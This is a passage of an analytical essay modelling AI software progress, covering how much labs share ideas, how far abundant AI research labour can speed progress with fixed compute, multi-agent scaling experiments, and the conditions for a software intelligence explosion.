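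They would also need to publish how fast their research staff and experiment compute grew over the same periods, because r also depends on the growth of these inputs. Outsiders could then calculate r at fixed training compute without relying on trends from the LSTM era.

Measuring ψ is harder, since it requires seeing how discovery changes when training runs stop growing. Ho suggests studying software progress among researchers who are short of compute. A company could put a fixed cap on run size for some teams and raise the cap over time for others, giving both groups the same staff and total experiment budget. If the teams with the fixed cap ran out of useful ideas sooner, the difference would indicate how much the larger runs replenish the supply.

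Ho also wants better estimates of progress in later training stages, and tests that remove individual innovations, run at larger scales than Gundlach's team could test. Reinforcement learning needs its own scaling curves that compare old and new methods applied to the same base models. Without them, a correction based on the main training run could be too large or too small for the models that companies now use in research.

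## Do AI companies draw on one shared stock of ideas or on their own?

Estimates of r often compare the software progress of the whole field with the research effort of one company. This mismatch is harmless if every company knows the same things, but if companies keep some discoveries secret, the returns to one company's research can differ from the returns for the field, even when every company has the same λ and φ.

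### One A for the field, or one for each company

In the shared version, all companies add to the same software level:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

If companies share one stock of ideas, R is the research effort of the whole field. Ideas are nonrival, so every company can use any idea it learns of. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models uses a shared stock and assumes that every company's software is equally good. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Ho calls that assumption "clearly false".

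Whitfill and Wu go to the other extreme and give each company i its own A:

growth of A_i = θ × A_i^φ × R_i^λ

R_i contains only the company's own compute and labour, and the equation has no term for anyone else's discoveries. Taken literally, the equation implies that DeepSeek's researchers learn nothing from Google's papers. This omission doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, which depend on how a company divides its budget between chips and staff. It matters more when they use the same equation to ask whether one company's algorithms could improve explosively.

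In the private version, companies waste effort by rediscovering each other's ideas, which lowers the efficiency of their software but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Suppose three equal companies with an r of 1.5 merge and pool their research. Their software eventually becomes 5.2 times (3^1.5) as efficient as it would have been without the merger, then grows at the same rate as before.

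### A mixed model

Real companies probably fall between these extremes. A simple way to represent this is to let each company's research build on a mixture of its own knowledge and the field's:

usable stock of company i = A_i^(1−s) × Ā^s

Ā is the field's average software level, and s is the weight of outside knowledge, from 0 (fully private) to 1 (fully shared). Putting the usable stock into the equation gives:

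growth of A_i = θ × (A_i^(1−s) × Ā^s)^φ × R_i^λ

Dividing by A_i turns this into a growth rate:

growth rate of A_i = θ × A_i^(φ(1−s) − 1) × Ā^(φs) × R_i^λ

For the growth rate to stay constant, the changes on the right-hand side have to cancel out. If every company's software grows at the rate g and every company's effort at g_R, then:

[φ(1−s) − 1] × g + φs × g + λ × g_R = 0

The two terms containing s cancel, which leaves the familiar result:

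g = λ/(1−φ) × g_R

If all companies grow at the same rate, the industry's steady growth rate is therefore the same whether they publish everything or nothing. This means researchers cannot estimate s from industry-wide trends, however good the data.

Now suppose one company speeds up while the others carry on as before. Ā no longer rises along with the company's own software, so only the exponent on A_i matters:

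company's own r = λ / [1 − φ(1−s)]

With φ = 2/3, λ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the company's own r is 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the field. If every company doubles its research effort, software eventually becomes 2.8 times as efficient as it would have been. If one company doubles its effort alone, its software eventually becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, because half the weight in its usable stock of ideas belongs to companies that have not sped up.

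These numbers are only an illustration, and s = 0.5 is not an estimate. The table shows how much the results depend on s. The last column gives the time a company slightly behind the average takes to close half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that the company has average research effort and that the field's software improves 3.5-fold a year.

| Weight of outside knowledge, s | r for the field | r for one company alone | Lead from ten times the average effort | Time to halve a gap |
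|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32× | 20 months |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10× | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 5.6× | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.0× | 8 months |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2× | 7 months |

Companies that fall behind catch up even when s is zero, because the ideas they have yet to find are easier to discover than the ones the leaders are looking for. Catching up is therefore not in itself evidence that knowledge spreads, though how fast it happens is more informative.

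The model also assumes the company is too small to affect the average. If its software made up half of Ā, its own r at s = 0.5 would be 1.0 instead of 0.75. A dominant company depends less on others because much of the field's knowledge is its own.

A more problematic assumption is that φ is positive. If φ is negative, other companies' discoveries make a company's search harder, and the result reverses. With φ = −0.5, λ = 1 and s = 0.5, r is 0.67 for the field and 0.8 for a company alone. The sign of φ depends on how economists measure software, so any estimate of s would also apply only to the measure used.

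### Research that company records leave out

Ho and Whitfill point out that both of their measures of research effort miss outside contributions. Paper counts have gaps, and the figures for OpenAI's staff and compute leave out the academics and rivals whose work its researchers use.

They suspect that this makes r too low. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at the leading companies, so including universities would reduce the measured growth of effort. In the worked example, company effort grows 2.3-fold a year and r is 1.5. If outside research had half the weight in total effort and grew by 23% a year, like Tadepalli's count of staff across the AI sector, r would be 2.4. The right weight could be much lower, though. Ho and Whitfill mention that outside ideas may be less useful to the leading companies, because it isn't clear that those ideas work at the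 scale of frontier models.

Dividing the growth of OpenAI's software by the growth of OpenAI's effort instead overstates r for a company acting alone, because it credits OpenAI's own researchers with progress that partly came from elsewhere. In the mixed model with s = 0.5, the division gives 1.5, twice the company's own r of 0.75. The higher figure suits a forecast in which AI speeds up research everywhere at once, and the lower one suits a forecast in which a single company automates its research first.

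### How much software differs between companies

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 to measure differences between developers. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. A developer has a positive company effect if its models score higher than their compute and release period predict.

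They convert these effects into compute. Ten times the training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so:

compute factor = 10^(company effect / 0.79)

Microsoft's effect of 1.41 corresponds to a factor of about 61 relative to small developers, while DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3. The same conversion gives about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but these two estimates are too imprecise to differ significantly from 1.

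Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest factors, although they were not the leaders in capability. Both released small models that learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, and the study counts only the compute for the small model. Mertens and colleagues deliberately include such "teacher models" in a company's "secret sauce". That makes sense for comparing products, but Microsoft's factor of 61 does not show that its researchers' ideas alone had the effect of 61 times as much compute.

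The comparison with small developers has the opposite problem, because the gaps would probably have been wider if these developers had all trained their own models from scratch. Many instead adapted models that larger companies had published, so they began with a large part of someone else's software. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 entries.

The study also finds that "shared" progress made the average developer 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods. This figure doesn't measure s, because "shared" in this regression means common to the average developer, and the result would have been the same if every company had made the same improvements privately. Among the ten major developers, the common gain is only about 2.2-fold and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

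At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute, so private knowledge can explain little of it. This result depends partly on a doubtful figure in their data for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later model. An overestimate would exaggerate the contribution of compute and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it does in their results. However, they find that compute remains the largest factor when they drop the least certain estimates.

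Even within a company, a single value of A is a rough average. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency need 41 times less compute than those at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one purpose may do badly on a general test.

The study is evidence that developers have some private advantage, but not enough to say precisely how large it is. Estimating s from the gaps would also require data on each developer's research effort, which few publish.

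### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals have reproduced several breakthroughs within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, yet within seven months built a system that scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed with their own within months. Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

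That is faster than the mixed model allows even when s is 1. In the model, outside knowledge helps only with a company's own research, but real companies also copy finished inventions. Some may already have been close to the same discovery. Ho also suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which news of a breakthrough is enough to make rivals try seriously to repeat it.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company begins a new era, such as that of reasoning models, and moves ahead. The others then work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance. An average lag can hide this pattern. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

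Leads also vary by skill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Copying ideas cannot explain all of this. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on an index of general capability, against GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If Moonshot had known everything OpenAI knew, and software had kept improving at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year, Moonshot would still have needed about a third of GPT-5's compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the gap between a third and an eleventh is large.

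Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the most likely explanation for much of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. That transfer was uneven. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 93% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

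A company that distils a rival's model gets some of that model's abilities without learning how the rival produced them. Its measured A rises, but its researchers may be no better at finding the next improvement. Quick catch-up on benchmarks therefore overstates how much research knowledge the companies share.

Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but not a full ten-fold one. Learning from rivals' research probably adds less, partly because large companies benefit from it too, by reading the academic literature, studying open models and hiring from smaller competitors.

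There is also evidence that AI companies copy each other only partly. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which would make little sense if they could simply adopt the leaders' methods. Ho cites research on other industries in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. Market value is not software efficiency, but the figure suggests that firms benefit substantially from each other's research while still needing their own.

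### Publishing less

The leading AI companies now publish much less about their methods than they used to. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept model weights and training procedures private, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model sizes, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems.

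Paper counts show a milder change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the industry-funded share of AI papers has fallen by 14% since 2020. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds some evidence of a general decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. That fall matters because Google DeepMind contributed 969 of the study's generative AI papers, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic.

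Companies have little commercial reason to publish. A study of 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion found that more than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper, according to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026). Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. One researcher quoted in the report contrasts AI with drug development, where patents protect published findings. Another notes that Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody paid to use it.

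These counts leave out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer to journals. The rest of the field has also become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Chinese companies publish more than American ones, according to Roughly Daily, a blog that reproduces part of *Science*'s coverage of the same study of private companies.

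The leading American companies can now use a growing supply of public research while adding less to it. A single s for the whole industry can't represent this, because s would need to be higher for what the leaders take in than for what their rivals can learn from the leaders.

Secrecy may also extend to outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

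### Researchers who never leave

People still carry ideas between companies, even when they publish nothing. A move into industry tends to make knowledge more private at first. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* finds that AI researchers who leave academia for good write 65% fewer papers a year. But they can later join or start a competitor.

*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) studies inventors across many industries who left innovative firms to start their own. The new firms did better than other entrants, especially when the parent firm had strong technology, which suggests that the founders took valuable knowledge with them. Innovation at the parent firm fell for a time after they left.

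AI models that do research would probably not carry ideas to rival companies as departing employees do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI models, unlike people, will presumably not be tempted to leave a company and start competitors. Some growth models imply that this would speed up technological progress tremendously. A likely reason is that companies invest more in research when they expect to keep the results.

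If AI systems make most of a company's discoveries, fewer employees will know enough to pass them on, and rivals will have to rediscover more for themselves. Whether the gain from extra investment would outweigh this loss to the rest of the field depends on how much companies now limit investment for fear of losing their knowledge, and on how much of that knowledge rivals use.

Distillation could still spread an AI researcher's abilities, but only if outsiders can use the model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). If a company kept such a model for its own research, its rivals could not gain the same advantage by hiring its staff or distilling the model. Ho expects the leaders' use of their best models in research to matter more over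 the next few years, and thinks it could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same.

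## What happens to progress if research labour becomes abundant while compute stays fixed?

A company that automates its research could multiply its workforce long before it could install many more chips. In the simplest model of this, labour jumps once by a factor N and then stays constant, while experiment compute stays fixed throughout. This model leaves out the feedback in which better software supplies still more AI labour. It also assumes that running the AI researchers doesn't use up chips needed for experiments.

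### A burst of progress that fades

With the Cobb-Douglas form, the jump raises research effort by a factor of N^(1−γ), so the pace of progress immediately rises by N^((1−γ)λ). As software improves, ideas get harder to find and the pace falls again:

pace relative to before the jump = N^((1−γ)λ) × (A/A₀)^(−β)

A₀ is the software level at the time of the jump. The pace is back at its old value when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens when:

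A/A₀ = N^((1−γ)λ/β)

In the earlier worked example, λ = 0.5, β = 1/3, γ = 0.4 and software improves 3.5-fold a year. If labour rises 1,000-fold, progress becomes 7.9 times as fast, and the doubling time of software efficiency drops from more than six months to 25 days. The last column of the table shows what would have happened without the jump, with labour and compute growing as before.

| Time since the jump | Pace relative to before | Software gain | Gain without the jump |
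|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 1× | 1× |
| 3 months | 4.3 | 6× | 1.4× |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 19× | 1.9× |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 80× | 3.5× |
| 2.1 years | 1.0 | 500× | 14× |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 1,300× | 43× |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 5,400× | 530× |

The company makes about five years of progress in just over two. After that, progress is slower than before the jump, because labour and compute have stopped growing. A company that had no jump but kept expanding both inputs would catch up after about eight years.

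A bigger jump makes the burst more intense but hardly any longer. If g₀ is the continuous growth rate before the jump, the pace returns to its old value after:

time = [1 − N^(−(1−γ)λ)] / (β × g₀)

If research labour jumps by a factor of N while compute stays fixed, software progress speeds up, then slows to its original growth rate, g₀, as improvements get harder to find. The return to g₀ takes at most 1/(β × g₀), or 2.4 years in the example, however large N is. Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. By the time growth is back to g₀, a tenfold jump in labour has given an eightfold software gain in 1.2 years, and a millionfold jump has given a 250,000-fold gain in just under 2.4 years.

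The size of the gain depends on the returns to labour alone, which are 0.9 here. If they were about 0.4, the earlier estimate for a γ of 0.67, a thousandfold jump in labour would improve software only 14-fold before the pace returned to normal. If they were about 2.7, as with a γ of zero, the gain would be a hundred-million-fold. Setting λ = 1 and β = 2/3 leaves λ/β and the total gain unchanged, but the pace first rises 63-fold, and the company gets the 500-fold gain in 14 months instead of 25.

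The gain is smaller if labour and compute are complements, because researchers then spend more time waiting for experiments. The table shows the same example with the more general CES form.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Initial rise in pace | Software gain before the pace returns to normal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 21× | 9,300× | 2.3 years |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 7.9× | 500× | 2.1 years |
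| 0.87 | 5.1× | 130× | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 3.9× | 11 months |
| 0 | None | None | – |

### Can research absorb a thousand times as many workers?

These calculations apply the same λ to a thousandfold increase in labour as to a small one, although estimates of λ come from far smaller changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay that uses λ = 0.75 in its projections, mentions that λ might change because a fast-growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share out.

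Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, shows how misleading a constant λ could be. If a share q of a job has to happen in sequence and workers can divide up the rest, N workers speed it up by:

speedup = 1 / [q + (1−q)/N]

Suppose the sequential share of the work, q, is 5%. Twenty workers then do the job about ten times as fast as one. Near 20 workers, 1% more workers add about 0.5% to the speed, as they would if λ were 0.5. But a thousandfold increase from 20 workers makes the job only 1.9 times as fast, because the sequential 5% takes as long as ever. Extrapolating with λ fixed at 0.5 would predict 32 times.

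*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tests this law on teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. The teams gained most on tasks that split cleanly into independent parts and almost nothing on highly sequential tasks.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, made a related argument about research in July 2026. Standard growth models allow arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

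He therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelisation technology: whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many factory changes at the same time, and software for managing teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the two inputs sets the limit:

effective research effort = min(raw research effort, parallelisation technology)

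Trammell describes two constraints on AI research. The first is that experiments take time. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips make each run shorter. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread out across promising directions.

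Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held back progress more than a lack of parallelisation technology. If so, historical data contain little information about where the limit lies.

After a single jump in labour, a rising limit on how much of it can be used would delay the gains more than reduce them. Suppose the company in the worked example gets 1,000 times as much labour but can at first use only 30 times as much as before, and this limit doubles every three months. Progress is initially 2.8 times as fast as before, instead of 7.9 times. Software still becomes 500 times as efficient before progress returns to its normal pace, but this takes about six months longer. If the limit never rises, software becomes only 21 times as efficient.

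The limit matters more if better software keeps adding AI researchers, which is the case Trammell is mainly concerned with. The standard result holds if parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technology being researched, progress can still explode, though it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't estimate which case applies to AI, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

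### Do AI researchers work together better than people?

One reply, which Trammell accepts, is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but he expects that number to remain finite.

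Sharing also has a drawback, because agents that see the same things tend to try the same things. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours improving a small language model after its main training. Their version slightly outperformed the one released by the model's developer, but they settled early on one recipe.

A long record of past attempts can also hinder agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that agents made smaller edits and reasoned less as their records grew. On a programming-contest problem, a team of four agents that had stopped improving gained only 1.4% from another 30 attempts each. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution, the team gained 9.2% from the same number of attempts, at about 60% of the cost.

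This result complicates measuring β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The agents' progress had stalled partly because of their own history, so an economist looking only at their scores would have overestimated β.

Another reply is that AI researchers can become more able as well as more numerous. Trammell notes that their research judgement might improve much faster than a person's, which would speed up progress without having to find work for more researchers. But more capable agents do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents on tasks where they could help each other without any loss to themselves. Twenty copies of OpenAI's o3-mini completed 187 tasks on average, while twenty copies of the stronger o3 completed 73.

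Developers could also make AI researchers more diverse. Trammell says that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that further training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. The benchmarks had known answers, and a second opinion on such tests mainly helps to catch mistakes, so the result may not carry over to research.

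### Tests with growing numbers of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

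He warns that such a test has to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group gets further in the same time, so it also faces harder ideas. The Jones equation suggests a way around this. With constant effort, its general solution rearranges to give the time needed to reach a given software level:

time = (A^β − A₀^β) / (β × θ × R^λ)

If every group starts from the same point and aims for the same score, only R differs between them, so the time each group needs is inversely proportional to R^λ. We can find λ by comparing these times, without estimating β. The choice of progress measure doesn't matter because every group has the same target.

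*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow a rough comparison of this kind. The researchers ran different numbers of agents on 30 machine-learning competitions and recorded where the agents would have ranked among human entrants. Each agent had its own GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. The table shows average percentile ranks, where 100 is best.

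| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents took three hours to reach the rank that one agent reached in 24. They were eight times as fast with four times the agents and GPUs, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.5. A single agent can get stuck improving one mediocre solution, whereas several agents can explore different solutions.

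Doubling the number of agents again, from four to eight, helped little. By interpolation, eight agents needed about 22 hours to match the rank that four reached in 24 hours, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.15. The standard errors are around 3.5 points, so the true λ could be much higher. A smooth curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to all their data implies that eight agents would need only about 11 hours.

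Sharing mattered more than the last doubling. Eight agents that never saw each other's solutions ended up barely ahead of a single agent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 agents a fixed time, usually 12 hours, on 12 automatically scored tasks, including writing fast GPU code and completing formal proofs. Some agents worked independently, and only the best result counted. Others worked in teams that shared a message board.

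Adding independent agents soon brought diminishing returns. Twenty agents achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from one agent to ten raises the expected best score by 1.5 standard deviations, going from ten to 100 adds another 1.0, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.7. Because each tenfold increase adds less than the last, no constant λ above zero fits this pattern.

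Teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested them. Splitting 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten gave scores 8–30% higher than one team of 100. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance rises and then falls as teams grow, while the amount of text the models process grows with the square of team size.

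This is fairly good evidence for Trammell's claims that coordination limits how many workers research can absorb and that better organisation raises the limit. For example, appointing one agent as manager made teams of ten perform worse than independent agents on all three tasks tested. But the evidence doesn't establish a limit near 100. Wang and colleagues ran the largest teams only once or twice per task. The message board's index also showed those teams only the newest and unread posts, so better tools might have helped them.

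Some of the flattening might also come from limits in the tasks themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that GPU code already running at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast, however many researchers work on it. But on one GPU task, the best of 100 independent agents scored 11.8 and the best of ten teams scored 16.5, so the independent agents had stopped well short of the task's limit.

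Results on the problem Trammell suggested are mixed. Tan and colleagues used nanochat, a similar small language model, to compare four independent agents with one agent that had the same total budget. If λ is below 1, the equation implies that the single agent should do better, because it works for longer without duplication. The two setups performed equally well on nanochat, and the four agents did 10–21% better on three other tasks. This suggests that working in parallel loses little at this small scale, although the comparison favours the four agents because one long session gets stuck.

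In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on the same nanochat problem formed separate teams for the model's design, training schedule and optimiser. They found seven improvements in different parts of the program, which suggests that researchers can pursue at least some training improvements at the same time.

In most of these tests, each new agent had its own equipment. Wang and colleagues gave every agent a separate scoring machine, with its own high-end GPU for the GPU-code tasks. In *ENPIRE* (2026), extra agents greatly shortened the search for a good way to control a robot, but each agent had its own robot. Labour and experimental capacity grew together in these cases, so the results probably overstate what labour could achieve alone.

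To test the effect of abundant labour with fixed compute, researchers would have to add agents while keeping the number of GPUs constant, and have the agents decide whose experiments to run. With the worked example's parameters, a thousand times as many agents should reach a given score 7.9 times as fast. A much smaller speedup would mean that labour and compute are strong complements, or that λ falls as the number of agents grows. Repeating the test with a GPU for every agent would help distinguish between these explanations.

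## When can improving software sustain its own acceleration?

After a single jump in labour, progress slows again because the workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find. But AI researchers are software running on chips, so every gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. If this feedback keeps progress accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

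Cunningham and colleagues point out that automating all AI research is not enough to make software progress sustain its own acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the workforce.

### The condition for each placement of compute

Whitfill and Wu close the loop by adding AI systems to the research staff:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is human labour, K_inf is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the effective compute that each of them needs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems match experts at today's running costs. Human labour would then be a negligible part of L, and L would grow in proportion to A.

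Research effort, R, may respond less strongly than labour does. Suppose R rises in proportion to A^x, with x between 0 and 1. The idea production equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(xλ − β)

Progress keeps accelerating if xλ is larger than β. This is the same as x × r > 1 or, because β = 1 − φ, φ + xλ > 1.

The value of x depends on how compute enters the model. If labour and compute are complements, the fixed stock of chips eventually caps research effort, so x is 0. Under Cobb-Douglas, x is labour's weight, 1 − γ. If the two are substitutes, AI labour eventually accounts for nearly all research effort and x is 1. It is also 1 if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, because both inputs then grow in proportion to A. The last column of the table uses the earlier worked example, with φ = 2/3, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4.

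| Placement of compute | x | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | 0 | φ > 1 | 0.67 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1 − γ | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.97 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.17 |
| Better software makes experiments cheaper (any σ) | 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.17 |

The same φ and λ therefore lead to an explosion in two rows but not in the others. Under Cobb-Douglas, the example falls just short of an explosion, and a γ below one-third would be enough to produce one.

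Whitfill and Wu find the condition φ > 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed staff of humans would already produce an explosion. Their near-frontier version of the equation belongs in this row, because better software doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments and they estimate that σ is close to zero.

Better research judgement, as in the AI Futures Model, could get around the cap. If judgement rose in proportion to A^j, the condition for complements would become φ + jλ > 1. In the example, judgement would have to improve by at least 0.67% for each 1% improvement in software, but nobody has measured j.

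### How soon the difference would show

The conditions describe how progress behaves in the long run, and it can behave differently at first. With σ at 2.58, labour's weight in research effort starts at 0.6 and rises as AI labour becomes more plentiful. In the example, progress accelerates only once that weight passes two-thirds, so it slows slightly until software reaches about 1.6 times its initial efficiency, then speeds up.

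The next table shows the example over four years. AI takes over the research when it matches the existing human effort, so there is no initial jump. At that point, software is improving 3.5-fold a year.

| Placement of compute | Gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | Pace after 4 years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 3.3× | 20× | 37× | 0.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.4× | 34× | 100× | 0.9 |
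| Better software makes experiments cheaper | 4.1× | 360× | 47,000× | 6 |

After a year the three paths are still close together. Measurements of software progress vary so widely that an outside observer could hardly tell the paths apart.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. AI development can cross this threshold before acceleration is visible. Progress can be rapid even below the threshold, because more productive research raises the speed without necessarily changing the feedback. The constant θ in the Jones equation likewise affects the pace but appears in none of the conditions.

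### Infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

In the last row, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 4.8 years, which economists call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, and treats it as a sign that some factor outside the model must start to determine progress before then.

Ord also argues that the equation makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. The equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research at once, but a company may have to train a new model before it benefits. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback the generation time. If generation time has a minimum length, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite gain, so efficiency cannot become infinite in that period. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their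 sum stays finite.

Progress can still be faster than exponential without this. Suppose that AI researchers in the example get the benefit of better software only every three months. After four years, software is about 3,000 times as efficient, instead of 47,000 times. After five years, by which time the original equation has broken down, it is about 470,000 times as efficient. For most practical purposes that is still an explosion, and the delay affects its timing more than whether progress accelerates.

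### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden published with Forethought the most detailed simulation of the loop with fixed hardware. It begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Experiment compute stays constant, and labour and compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights.

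The results depend on three quantities. The first is how much faster software progress becomes when the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers pointed to speedups of 10 to 28 times. A simple calculation with their own equation gives 15, the product of 2.8 from having more researchers and 5.5 from faster thinking. They do not discount the faster thinking for duplicated work. They chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

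After that jump, the returns to labour determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and raised it to 4 with adjustments like those of Eth and Davidson. They then lowered it to a median of 1.2 to account for the lack of new experiment compute, the fixed scale of hardware and the growing difficulty of research. The total upward and total downward adjustments are each far larger than the final estimate's distance from 1.

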